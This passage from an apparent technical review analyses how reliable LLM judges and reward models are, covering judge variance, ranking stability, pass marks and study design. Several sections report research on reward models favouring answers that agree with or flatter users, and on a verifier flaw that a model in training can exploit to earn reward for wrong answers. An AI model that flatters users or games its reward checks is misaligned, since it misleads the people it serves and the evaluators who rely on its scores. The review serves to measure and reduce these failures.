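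For GPT-5.2's answers, with one answer per question and one judge, the four parts of the variance are 0.008, 0.001, 0.007 and 0.339. The last part, which comes from the choice of judge, makes up over 95% of the total. The risk to rankings is smaller than this share suggests, because the share includes each judge's general leniency, which cancels when the same judge scores every model.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges. If a model answers each question five times, each of the five judges scores one answer. If it answers only once, the judges take turns in random order, so each scores 16 of the 80 questions. This gives every judge equal weight and requires no more scores than using a single judge. They tested the method by repeatedly drawing samples from their data and checking how often the top model differed from the full panel's winner.

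| Method | Different winner, 5 scores per question | Different winner, 50 scores per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges for each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

Collecting more scores from one judge did not help, because that judge favoured the same models every time. However, the panel's top three models were within 0.14 points of each other, and Gemini led GPT-5.2 by only 0.03, so picking a different winner from the three would rarely be a serious mistake. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations scored from 1 to 5, the winner led by 0.5 points. A single judge picked a different winner in about 20% of samples there, and the other three methods never did.

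Rotation cancels the average differences between the judges, but not a bias they share. It also treats the panel's average as correct, although that average includes GPT-5.2's scores for itself. Without GPT-5.2 as a judge, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 would be 0.16 points instead of 0.03.

### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how large a gap between two systems has to be before a benchmark can detect it. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) three times each on a scale of 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand built from questions on which systems' scores differed widely.

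The analysis uses generalizability theory, with the system instead of the item as the thing being measured. The score of system $s$ on item $i$ from judge $j$ in run $r$ is:

$$\text{score} = \mu + S_s + I_i + J_j + SI_{si} + SJ_{sj} + IJ_{ij} + SIJ_{sij} + E_{sijr}$$

$S$, $I$ and $J$ are the parts due to the system, the item and the judge, combinations such as $SJ$ are their interactions, and $E$ is run-to-run variation.

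When the same judges score two systems on the same items, a hard item or a harsh judge affects both systems equally. The terms $I_i$, $J_j$ and $IJ_{ij}$ therefore cancel, leaving the *relative error variance*:

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

Here $n_i$, $n_j$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The *minimum detectable difference* is:

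$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

The 2 accounts for the error in both systems' averages. A real gap of exactly this size would be statistically significant only about half the time, so the name is a slight overstatement. The gap would have to be about 1.4 times as large to be detected 80% of the time.

Adding items reduces every part of the error except $\sigma^2_{sj}/n_j$, the judges' disagreement about particular systems. On MT-Bench questions with one judge, the minimum detectable difference was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with 80. Anand's published variances imply that it would be about 0.47 with unlimited items. Adding a second judge at 30 items would lower it to about 0.48, almost as much as adding unlimited items with one judge.

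The same term limits how reliable a single judge can be. The table shows this limit for all nine judges and for the six current ones, which Anand considers the more realistic panel. The other three were an outdated model, a deliberately weak one, and a copy of another judge accessed through a different provider.

| Questions from | Minimum detectable difference (30 items, one of nine judges) | Reliability limit, nine judges | Reliability limit, six current judges |
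|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Anand's own set | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anand's own set has the largest minimum detectable difference, but the systems also differ most on it. Their averages span 2.63 points there, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench.

Anand then examined 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. The median was equivalent to 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, and all 17 were below the 0.54 that the benchmark can detect with its usual 80 items. The improvements may still be real, because the formula treats the judge as a random pick from many possible judges, while researchers often agree on one. If the judge is fixed, its tendency to score particular systems higher or lower becomes part of what "better" means on that benchmark. Using Anand's variances, the minimum detectable difference would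 then be about 0.25 points, and only about 0.1 if the questions were fixed too. Many of the published gaps could therefore be repeatable with the same judge and questions but disappear with others.

Scoring more items in fresh sessions can't show whether the better system would still win if the scoring took place in the middle of a long conversation.

Anand also tested four judges on choosing the better of two answers, using 12 systems. The judges agreed much more closely about the systems, and the reliability limit rose to 0.99. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, which is more than the median published improvement of 7.0 points. Even with both orders balanced, the smallest gap that one judge could detect with 500 items was 10.1 points. According to the formula, this minimum would still be about 9.2 points with unlimited items, because the judges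 still disagree somewhat about the systems. That suggests the small number of items is not the main cause, although Anand attributes the minimum to it.

### Do rankings survive?

There is good evidence that the broad order of systems is stable. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports the same order of models in every resampling of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 questions, and a rank correlation of at least 0.85 among three judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models' answers with a fixed opponent's in ten runs. On Arena-Hard's 500 questions, pairs of runs disagreed on about 5% of verdicts, but the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in every run.

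*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that a minority-verdict rate of 13.6% would produce 13.6 wrong outcomes per run on a benchmark of 100 questions, which Yagubyan considers enough to reverse gaps of up to 10 points. But many of these errors cancel, since some turn wins into losses and others turn losses into wins. If they are independent, a system's win rate has a standard deviation of at most about 3.7 points (√13.6) from run to run, and the gap between two systems has one of about 5.2. A real gap of 10 points would then reverse about 3% of the time, and a gap of 3 points about 28% of the time.

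The order of models with similar scores is much less stable. In the Gemini test, two neighbouring Llama models swapped places in four of the ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a less stable judge, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Changing the judge had a larger effect. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered roughly 13 of the 45 pairs of models differently, although some answers had been cut off at a length limit, which may have affected the judges differently. Of 15 results predicted in advance, such as a newer model beating an older one, 12 held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge.

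Some models would be too close to rank reliably even if the judge never varied. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine pairs of adjacent models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate statistically. The number was still six after averaging out the judge's variation, because 500 questions are too few to separate such similar models.

*MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, has the same problem with 39 models. Their question-answering scores run from 0.49 to 0.70 on a 0-to-1 scale, so models next to each other in the ranking are about 0.006 apart on average. When GPT-4o mini repeated its judgments on 200 items, the 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the quality it was judging. Repeat variation alone could therefore make many neighbouring models trade places in a set of that size, although a set four times as large would halve the width of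 these intervals. Switching between three judges made individual scores vary two to four times as much as repeating the request did.

Uncertainty about the questions adds to this. In question answering, confidence intervals overlapped for 36 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models, and the top model was statistically indistinguishable from 15 others. Checking for overlap is stricter than necessary because all the models answered the same questions. A direct test of each difference, like the one in the Gemini study, would probably separate more of them. Still, the advice in *MÖVE* to read such rankings as broad tiers is sound. For neighbours in Anand's top ten, one judge had a 45% to 49% chance of getting the order wrong. Their real gaps were only about 0.01 points, so a buyer who picked the wrong model would lose very little, though the error matters more when a prize or a headline depends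 on first place.

### Pass marks

When there is a pass mark, a small shift in scores can change who passes. Suppose five essays score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the pass mark is 7, so two essays pass. If praise from the user adds one point to every score, three pass, and if it adds two points, four pass. The correlation and the consistency ICC stay at 1.0 in both cases, so neither detects the change. The number of changed results depends on how many scores are close to the mark, as it did when pass rates fell after judges saw failing earlier scores.

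Averaging several scores reduces random error, but it can make a wrong decision more likely when all the scores are shifted in the same direction. Suppose an essay deserves a 6.8, the pass mark is 7, and the judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The essay has a 34% chance of wrongly passing on a single score, but only a 2% chance on the average of 25 scores. If the context adds 0.4 points to every score, the chance rises to 66% on a single score and 98% on the average of 25.

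Sunkavalli measured how many decisions a harsh judge would change. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed according to the human marks but failed according to Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting its average with 100 human-marked essays cut these false fails to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so 26% of the decisions still disagreed with the human marks. Those marks are an uncertain standard, but the judges also failed too many essays in a set of English essays with two trained markers. Measured against the second marker, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, while the first marker wrongly failed 4%.

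Adding the same number of points to every score can't fully correct a judge whose harshness depends on the quality of the essay. On two of the four English sets, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. One set showed no such pattern, and another showed the reverse. A school would have to check this on its own essays.

*Agent Capsules* (2026) describes a system that combines the work of several AI agents to save money, and automatically stops doing so if a judge's quality score falls below 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. On identical outputs, Claude Opus gave an average score of 0.725 and GPT-4o scored about 0.17 higher, so the same work would fail with one judge and pass with the other. Each judge's own scores varied by only 0.01 to 0.03 between runs, so scoring the work again with the same judge would not reveal the disagreement.

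Pass marks are also an exception to the rule that common shifts cancel between systems. Suppose all of system A's answers score 6.8, while half of B's score 8 and half score 5. With a pass mark of 7, B has the higher pass rate, 50% to 0%. If the context adds 0.4 points to every answer's score, A's pass rate rises to 100% while B's stays at 50%. Their order by pass rate reverses, although the gap between their average scores is unchanged.

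*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, gives some idea of how often shifting scores change rankings. A result passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part of the rubric gets less than 3 out of 5. Some agents rank very differently depending on the measure, such as Qwen Code running on GPT-6 Sol, which ranks 17th of 19 by average score but 8th by pass rate. Lowering every overall score by ten points would have the same effect on passes as raising the cutoff by ten, so moving the cutoff shows roughly how the same shift in every score would affect the ranking by pass rate. That ranking stayed largely the same for cutoffs from 75% to 90%. At 95%, only 7.4% of results passed, and the rank correlation with the original order fell to 0.87. A judge ten points too harsh would therefore change this ranking more than one ten points too lenient.

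## What do shifting scores do to reward models and the training that uses them?

When developers train a model on scores, nobody checks most of them. Training adjusts the model many thousands of times, making high-scoring kinds of answer more common and low-scoring kinds rarer. Random errors in the scores partly cancel out, but if the scores always favour the same kind of answer, such as one that agrees with the user, the model learns to produce it.

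### Single numbers and written judgments

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative from generative reward models by how they produce a score. A *discriminative* reward model is a language model with an added output layer that converts a prompt and an answer into a single number. A *generative* reward model writes out a judgment that contains the score. An LLM judge becomes a generative reward model when a developer uses its scores to train another model.

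A discriminative reward model doesn't sample tokens, so it gives nearly the same score each time it reads the same input. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored answers with three such models on a different type of chip and at a higher numerical precision. The new rewards correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more.

A generative model varies from run to run like any other judge. Huawei Cloud's post-training team proposes a measure of this variation in *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes how the team trains AI agents. The reward model scores $G$ attempts at each of $N$ tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeats this $T$ times:

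$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{N G T}\sum_{n,i,t}\left(R_{n,i}^{(t)} - \bar R_{n,i}\right)^2$$

Here $R_{n,i}^{(t)}$ is the score of attempt $i$ at task $n$ in run $t$, and $\bar R_{n,i}$ is its average score over the runs. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4, so the factor of 4 makes $C$ run from 0 to 1. If one attempt in ten gets a 0 in half of the runs and a 1 in the other half, while the rest never change, $C$ is 0.9. $C$ could also be 0.9 if every attempt's score varied slightly. Since consistent scores can still be wrong, the team also checks the reward model's accuracy on individual criteria, its ranking of attempts at the same task, and the direction and size of the resulting training signal. A reward model has to reach a minimum on each of the five measures.

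For a discriminative model, $C$ would be almost exactly 1 even if the model were flawed. Its reliability is better understood as how stable its scores are when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by having another model reword each prompt three times. They defined reliability as 1 minus the ratio of the variance in an answer's reward across rewordings to the total variance. Reliability ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 for seven reward models, and rewording typically moved a reward by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations.

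These reliabilities are a little too high as estimates for most training, because the total variance includes differences between prompts and training usually compares answers to the same prompt. Those differences made up 34% to 64% of the total variance. Using only the variance within prompts, the reliabilities would be roughly 0.91 to 0.98, or higher if rewording a prompt shifts the rewards of all its answers together.

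A reward model could also pass this test by ignoring the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore attached each answer to four random other prompts, which lowered its reward by an average of 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model. Of the five prompts, the answer's own gave the highest reward in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Tulu 3 had the smallest drop and one of the highest reliabilities under rewording, at 0.99. Some of its stability may come from giving the prompt little weight, although another model had the same reliability and a drop of 3.37 standard deviations.

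Removing earlier turns had a much larger effect than rewording. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted everything before the user's last message in 163 longer conversations, the final answer's reward moved by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 models. The shift isn't necessarily a fault, since a request such as "make it shorter" means little without the earlier turns.

### Which errors survive training?

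Developers often train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Under the usual assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If answer 1's reward is one point higher than answer 2's, answer 1 wins with a probability of 0.73. Adding two points to both rewards doesn't change this probability. But if answer 2 agrees with the user and only its reward rises by two points, the probability falls to 0.27. A developer who used these probabilities to label training data would then label the worse answer as better 73% of the time.

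This kind of training uses only the differences between rewards, so it doesn't set their general level for a prompt. That is harmless when a developer picks the best answer to each prompt, but not when the developer accepts every answer above a fixed reward. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the answers in one half of a dataset. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% in the other half. In a related dataset, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models, although some of that increase may reflect better answers.

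Subtracting each prompt's average reward removes the common shifts, but it also removes some information about which prompts have better answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this before selecting the top 30% of answers, the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The worst-affected model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

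Group-based reinforcement learning removes common shifts by design. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model in training writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program calculates an *advantage* for each:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the worst one flatters the user and gets 6 instead of 4. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group's mean, which is the numerator of the formula.

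| Answer | Deserved reward | Centred | Reward with flattery | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 4 | −1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Second-worst | 5 | −0.5 | 5 | −1 |
| Second-best | 6 | +0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Best | 7 | +1.5 | 7 | +1 |

Training no longer discourages the flattering answer or encourages the second-best one. The answer that was second-worst now has the lowest reward in the group. Its advantage, after division by the standard deviation, falls from −0.45 to −1.41, so training discourages it about three times as strongly even though its own reward hasn't changed.

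The division also magnifies small errors. If random error makes the rewards of four equally good answers differ by a few hundredths of a point, their advantages are as large as in a group with real differences. If the reward model gives one of eight correct answers a 0 and the other seven a 1, the first gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

As with benchmark pass rates, a shift shared by all the scores no longer cancels if the program first converts them to pass or fail. Huawei's team, for example, trains on rewards of 0 or 1. With a pass mark of 6, scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7 become rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the context adds two points to every score, all four answers get a reward of 1, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

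### How much random error can training tolerate?

Most experiments on this question use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding. The researchers corrupt some of the rewards and measure how much the trained model suffers. These rewards are verdicts of right or wrong, not scores on a scale. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises the errors in one number:

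$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that earn the reward, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that do. $J$ is the TPR minus the FPR. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random gives a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3, so $J$ is 0.4. In theory, the model then learns at 40% of the normal rate. It would stop improving if $J$ were 0 and get worse if $J$ were negative.

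Real results only partly fit this prediction, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the maths benchmark MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ predicts only slower learning at that rate.

How the errors are grouped also matters. The review reports that flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards cut it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain this. In a group where every answer is correct, flipping all the rewards leaves them equal and has no effect, while flipping one creates a large false advantage.

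Researchers disagree about how much error is safe. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, up to 30% wrong references made little difference. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% wrong references, but on graph problems they got worse at 50%, as did Llama. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no safe level.

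The same paper gives a reason to distrust the more optimistic results. Training on entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by only 8.6% compared with clean data, so a small loss with 40% wrong labels doesn't prove that the model learned from the correct rewards. Some of the improvement may come from training reinforcing skills the model already had. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether Qwen models can learn maths from incorrect rewards, so results from other model families are probably a better guide.

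Flattery is a different problem because it isn't random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that when a language model does the checking, its errors are neither uniform nor independent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a systematic error on a simple task. A model has to convert six digits into six pairs, but the checking program looks only at the last pair. Each pair has four possible values, so a random guess passes about a quarter of the time, and $J$ starts near 0.75. But an answer with only the last pair correct earns the same reward as a fully correct one. If the model learns to produce such answers, most of its wrong answers will pass, and $J$ will fall towards 0. Measuring $J$ before training therefore can't show how much harm a systematic error will do.

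An average error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of answer. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) points out that a checker with few errors overall may reject correct answers much more often in one language than in another. A single correction can't fix the errors in both languages. Similarly, a reward model that errs mainly when the user is wrong will have a low average error rate if most users are right.

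Random errors in preference labels can produce a systematic bias in the reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs before training reward models on them. In theory, swapping 20% of the pairs lowers a preference probability of 0.73 to 0.64, so the better answer is still preferred, but by less. In the experiment, the average gap between the two answers' rewards halved with 16% of pairs swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With half of the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but the rewards tended to rise with the length of the answer, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

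### Where does a reward for agreement come from?

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a user's wrong suggestion changes which answer a discriminative reward model prefers. The user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. The table shows how often models that had preferred the correct answer switched to the suggested one.

| Reward model | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
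|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |

These shifts are item-specific and large enough to reverse the training signal. Some switches may be near-ties that any added sentence could have tipped, but near-ties are unlikely to explain rates above 50%. Skywork models had reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.97 in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's rewording test, so a high score on that test doesn't rule out this bias.

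One possible source is the human preferences that reward models train on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
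|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Many of the larger gaps occur where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena's gap of 23.4 percentage points for invalid moral claims is a clear exception. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this pattern weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter by preferring agreement.

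However, a weak preference in the data can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. If nothing else influenced people's choices, a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn to give the more agreeable answer an extra ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35 points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats training as a search for high rewards that also keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The solution to this standard problem is:

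$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before and after training, and $\beta$ is how heavily training weights the reward. If every answer's score shifts by the same amount, every answer's weight is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. If only the agreeable answer gains 0.35 points, its odds are multiplied by $e^{0.35\beta}$. A model that originally agreed 10% of the time would then agree 14% of the time at a $\beta$ of 1, 39% at 5 and 79% at 10.

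This calculation ignores accuracy and other qualities people care about, which may count against an agreeable answer. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparison data. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a user's moral claim was invalid, and strong training on such pairs would make agreement less common.

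Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on an LLM judge's scores, though they did not train any models on the three datasets. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request had not mentioned sycophancy. For each value, the researchers then trained the model with GRPO, once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with a rubric that favoured its opposite.

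After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases with the emphasised rubrics, 37.89% with a neutral rubric and 36.93% with the opposite rubrics. The gap of 2.95 percentage points between emphasised and opposite rubrics is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and was still growing at the end, so longer training might have widened it further.

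The researchers chose values because a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement, and 20 random values produced differences in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training with a well-meant rubric can make a model sycophantic, but not how often this happens.

### When should a reward depend on what the user says?

A reward has to depend on the user's message, because a preference such as "I prefer short answers" changes which answer is best. But when a user suggests an answer to a factual question, as in "I think the answer is 12", the suggestion doesn't affect which answer is correct, so the gap between two answers' rewards should be the same whichever one the user suggests.

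A reward model can also depend too little on the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models score solutions to maths problems without the questions. This generally changed the rewards less than removing parts of the solution did. When the reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% when no reward model was used.

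Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. This may be too harsh, because solutions often repeat the numbers from the question, so removing the question may take away little information. Changing the numbers in the question strongly affected the rewards, which suggests that the models do respond to conflicts between the question and the solution. But without the question, they can't detect that an otherwise correct solution answers a different problem.

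How a reward should treat a user's suggestion is less clear when the suggestion is probably right. Suppose users suggest the correct answer 80% of the time. A reward model that always favoured the suggestion would be right 80% of the time, perhaps more often than it would be on its own. But a chatbot trained on those rewards would learn to repeat the suggestion, so it would be wrong whenever the user was wrong, and users would learn nothing from asking it. A reward for correctness should therefore be independent of the suggestion, for the same reason that a second mark should be independent of the teacher's 9.

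Many messages contain both a legitimate request and a claim that may be false. If a student writes "I worked for weeks on this proof and I'm proud of it", a reward model can reasonably favour a kind tone, but it shouldn't favour an answer that overlooks an error in the proof. One benchmark in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where in training sycophancy emerges, can't make this distinction because it counts any answer that matches the user's stated opinion as sycophantic.

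Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead label the user's claim first, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and count agreement as a fault only when the claim called for correction or qualification. Their automatic grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. The approach works best when someone can establish whether the claim is true. For contested moral claims, labelers also have to decide how much a good answer should disagree.

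Information about the user raises the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, while a profile of a different person made little difference. The study measured the models' answers, not rewards, but a reward model that sees the same profile could favour the same agreement. A profile that describes the user as a beginner is a good reason to reward a simpler explanation of a mistake, but not an answer that leaves the mistake out.

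## How can context effects be measured and reduced?

Anyone with access to a judge can measure how much its scores depend on the conversation by scoring the same items in several contexts and comparing the averages. A useful study takes a few thousand calls.

### A study with ten conditions

Suppose a school wants to test a judge that scores essays from 1 to 10. It uses the same essays, scoring instructions, temperature and dated version of the model throughout, and turns off memory. The instructions tell the judge to score each essay independently of other essays, earlier scores and the user's opinion, so any change in score they cause is an error. The judge scores every essay in ten conditions.

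| Condition | What comes before the essay | Compare with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Instructions only | | |
| Exact repeat | Instructions only | Fresh session | Run-to-run variation, or a change in the service |
| Neutral talk | Unrelated conversation | Fresh session | Effect of a long conversation |
| Balanced history | Strong and weak essays with fitting scores | Neutral talk | Effect of having scored other work |
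| Low and high earlier score | "Earlier score: 3" or "9" | Each other | Pull of an earlier score |
| Low and high irrelevant number | "Locker number: 3" or "9" | Each other | Anchoring |
| Low and high self-rating | "I wrote this and I'd give it a 3" or "a 9" | Each other | Pull of the author's opinion |

Using the same two numbers in the last three rows makes their effects comparable. The school should also compare the average of the two earlier-score conditions with the fresh session to see whether the mere presence of an earlier score makes the judge stricter.

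The neutral talk has to match the balanced history in both tokens and turns. Each essay should also get its own randomly chosen history. If the whole study used one history, any effect of its peculiarities would look like an effect of histories in general.

The calls for all ten conditions should run in a single random order, so that an update to the model affects every condition alike. Sunkavalli added a check for such updates in *LLM Judges as Raters*. At temperature 0, every judge scored the same 12 extra essays at the start of data collection, when the date changed, and at the end. A change in those scores would have stopped the study.

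### What each part of the score answers

Following generalizability theory, the analysis divides each score into an overall average plus parts for the item, the context, the item-by-context interaction and the run. The item part shows which essays are better. The context part shows how much a context raises or lowers scores overall, which can change which essays pass. The interaction part shows how much a context affects some essays more than others, which can change their ranking. The run part shows how much a score varies when the same essay is scored again in the same context.

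To estimate the item-specific shift, the school takes each essay's average score in one condition and subtracts its average in another. With $K$ runs in each condition, these differences have a variance of:

$$\text{Var}(D) = \sigma^2_{\text{shift}} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{K}$$

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6, and $K$ is 5. Run-to-run variation then accounts for 0.144 of the total variance of 0.64. The remaining 0.496 corresponds to item-specific shifts with a standard deviation of 0.70.

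### How many essays does the study need?

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about this many essays:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{Var}(D)}{\delta^2}$$

To detect a shift of 0.25 points when the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the school would need 7.84 × 0.64/0.0625, or about 81 essays. The number is this low because every condition uses the same essays, so differences in their quality cancel out. With different essays in each condition and scores with a standard deviation of 1.5, the school would need about 565 essays per condition. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for the same reason.

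The 0.8 has to include whatever run-to-run variation is left after averaging. If it describes only the item-specific shifts, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.6, the requirements are higher:

| Runs per condition | Essays | Calls for two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 342 |
| 2 | 126 | 504 |
| 5 | 99 | 990 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,800 |

Scoring more essays is therefore a better use of calls than repeating runs on the same essays, unless essays are scarce. But separating item-specific shifts from run-to-run variation within each context requires at least two runs per condition.

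The sample size is the number of essays, not the number of calls to the model. Scoring 90 essays ten times in each of two conditions gives 90 independent differences. An analysis that counted the repeats as 900 independent differences would report a standard error less than half the correct one. Temkit estimated that its 8,387 bias scores, which came from only 63 items, were worth about 870 independent observations. Essays can also be related, for example when the same student wrote several. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

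Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. Miller gives the example of a model whose probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true/false questions. At temperature 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, which removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the judge returns only a number and the provider reveals the token probabilities, it is better to use them to calculate the average score, such as the 6.2 for Monday's essay, from a single call.

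The study makes five main comparisons, leaving aside the exact repeat. If there were no context effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. Holm's procedure, which the software package *evalci* (2026) includes, limits this chance to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Planning for the strictest threshold raises the number of essays needed from 126 to 187, with two runs per condition. Ten conditions would take 3,740 calls. These would cost about $16 at the rate Sunkavalli paid (about $460 for 110,571 calls), although long histories would add to that.

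### How to show that scores are stable

A study that finds no significant shift hasn't shown that the scores are stable. Suppose the scores of ten essays shift by an average of 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.37 to 0.77, so the result is not significant, but the real average shift could be three quarters of a point.

To show stability, the school needs an *equivalence test*. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard method, *two one-sided tests* (TOST). The researcher first chooses a margin $\varepsilon$, the smallest shift that would matter, then tests separately whether the data rule out a shift of $-\varepsilon$ or lower and a shift of $+\varepsilon$ or higher. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the two conditions are equivalent for practical purposes. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the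 shift lies entirely between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.

A shift can be statistically significant and still pass this test. With 1,000 essays and an average shift of 0.06, the 90% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.10. This interval excludes zero but is well inside a margin of 0.25.

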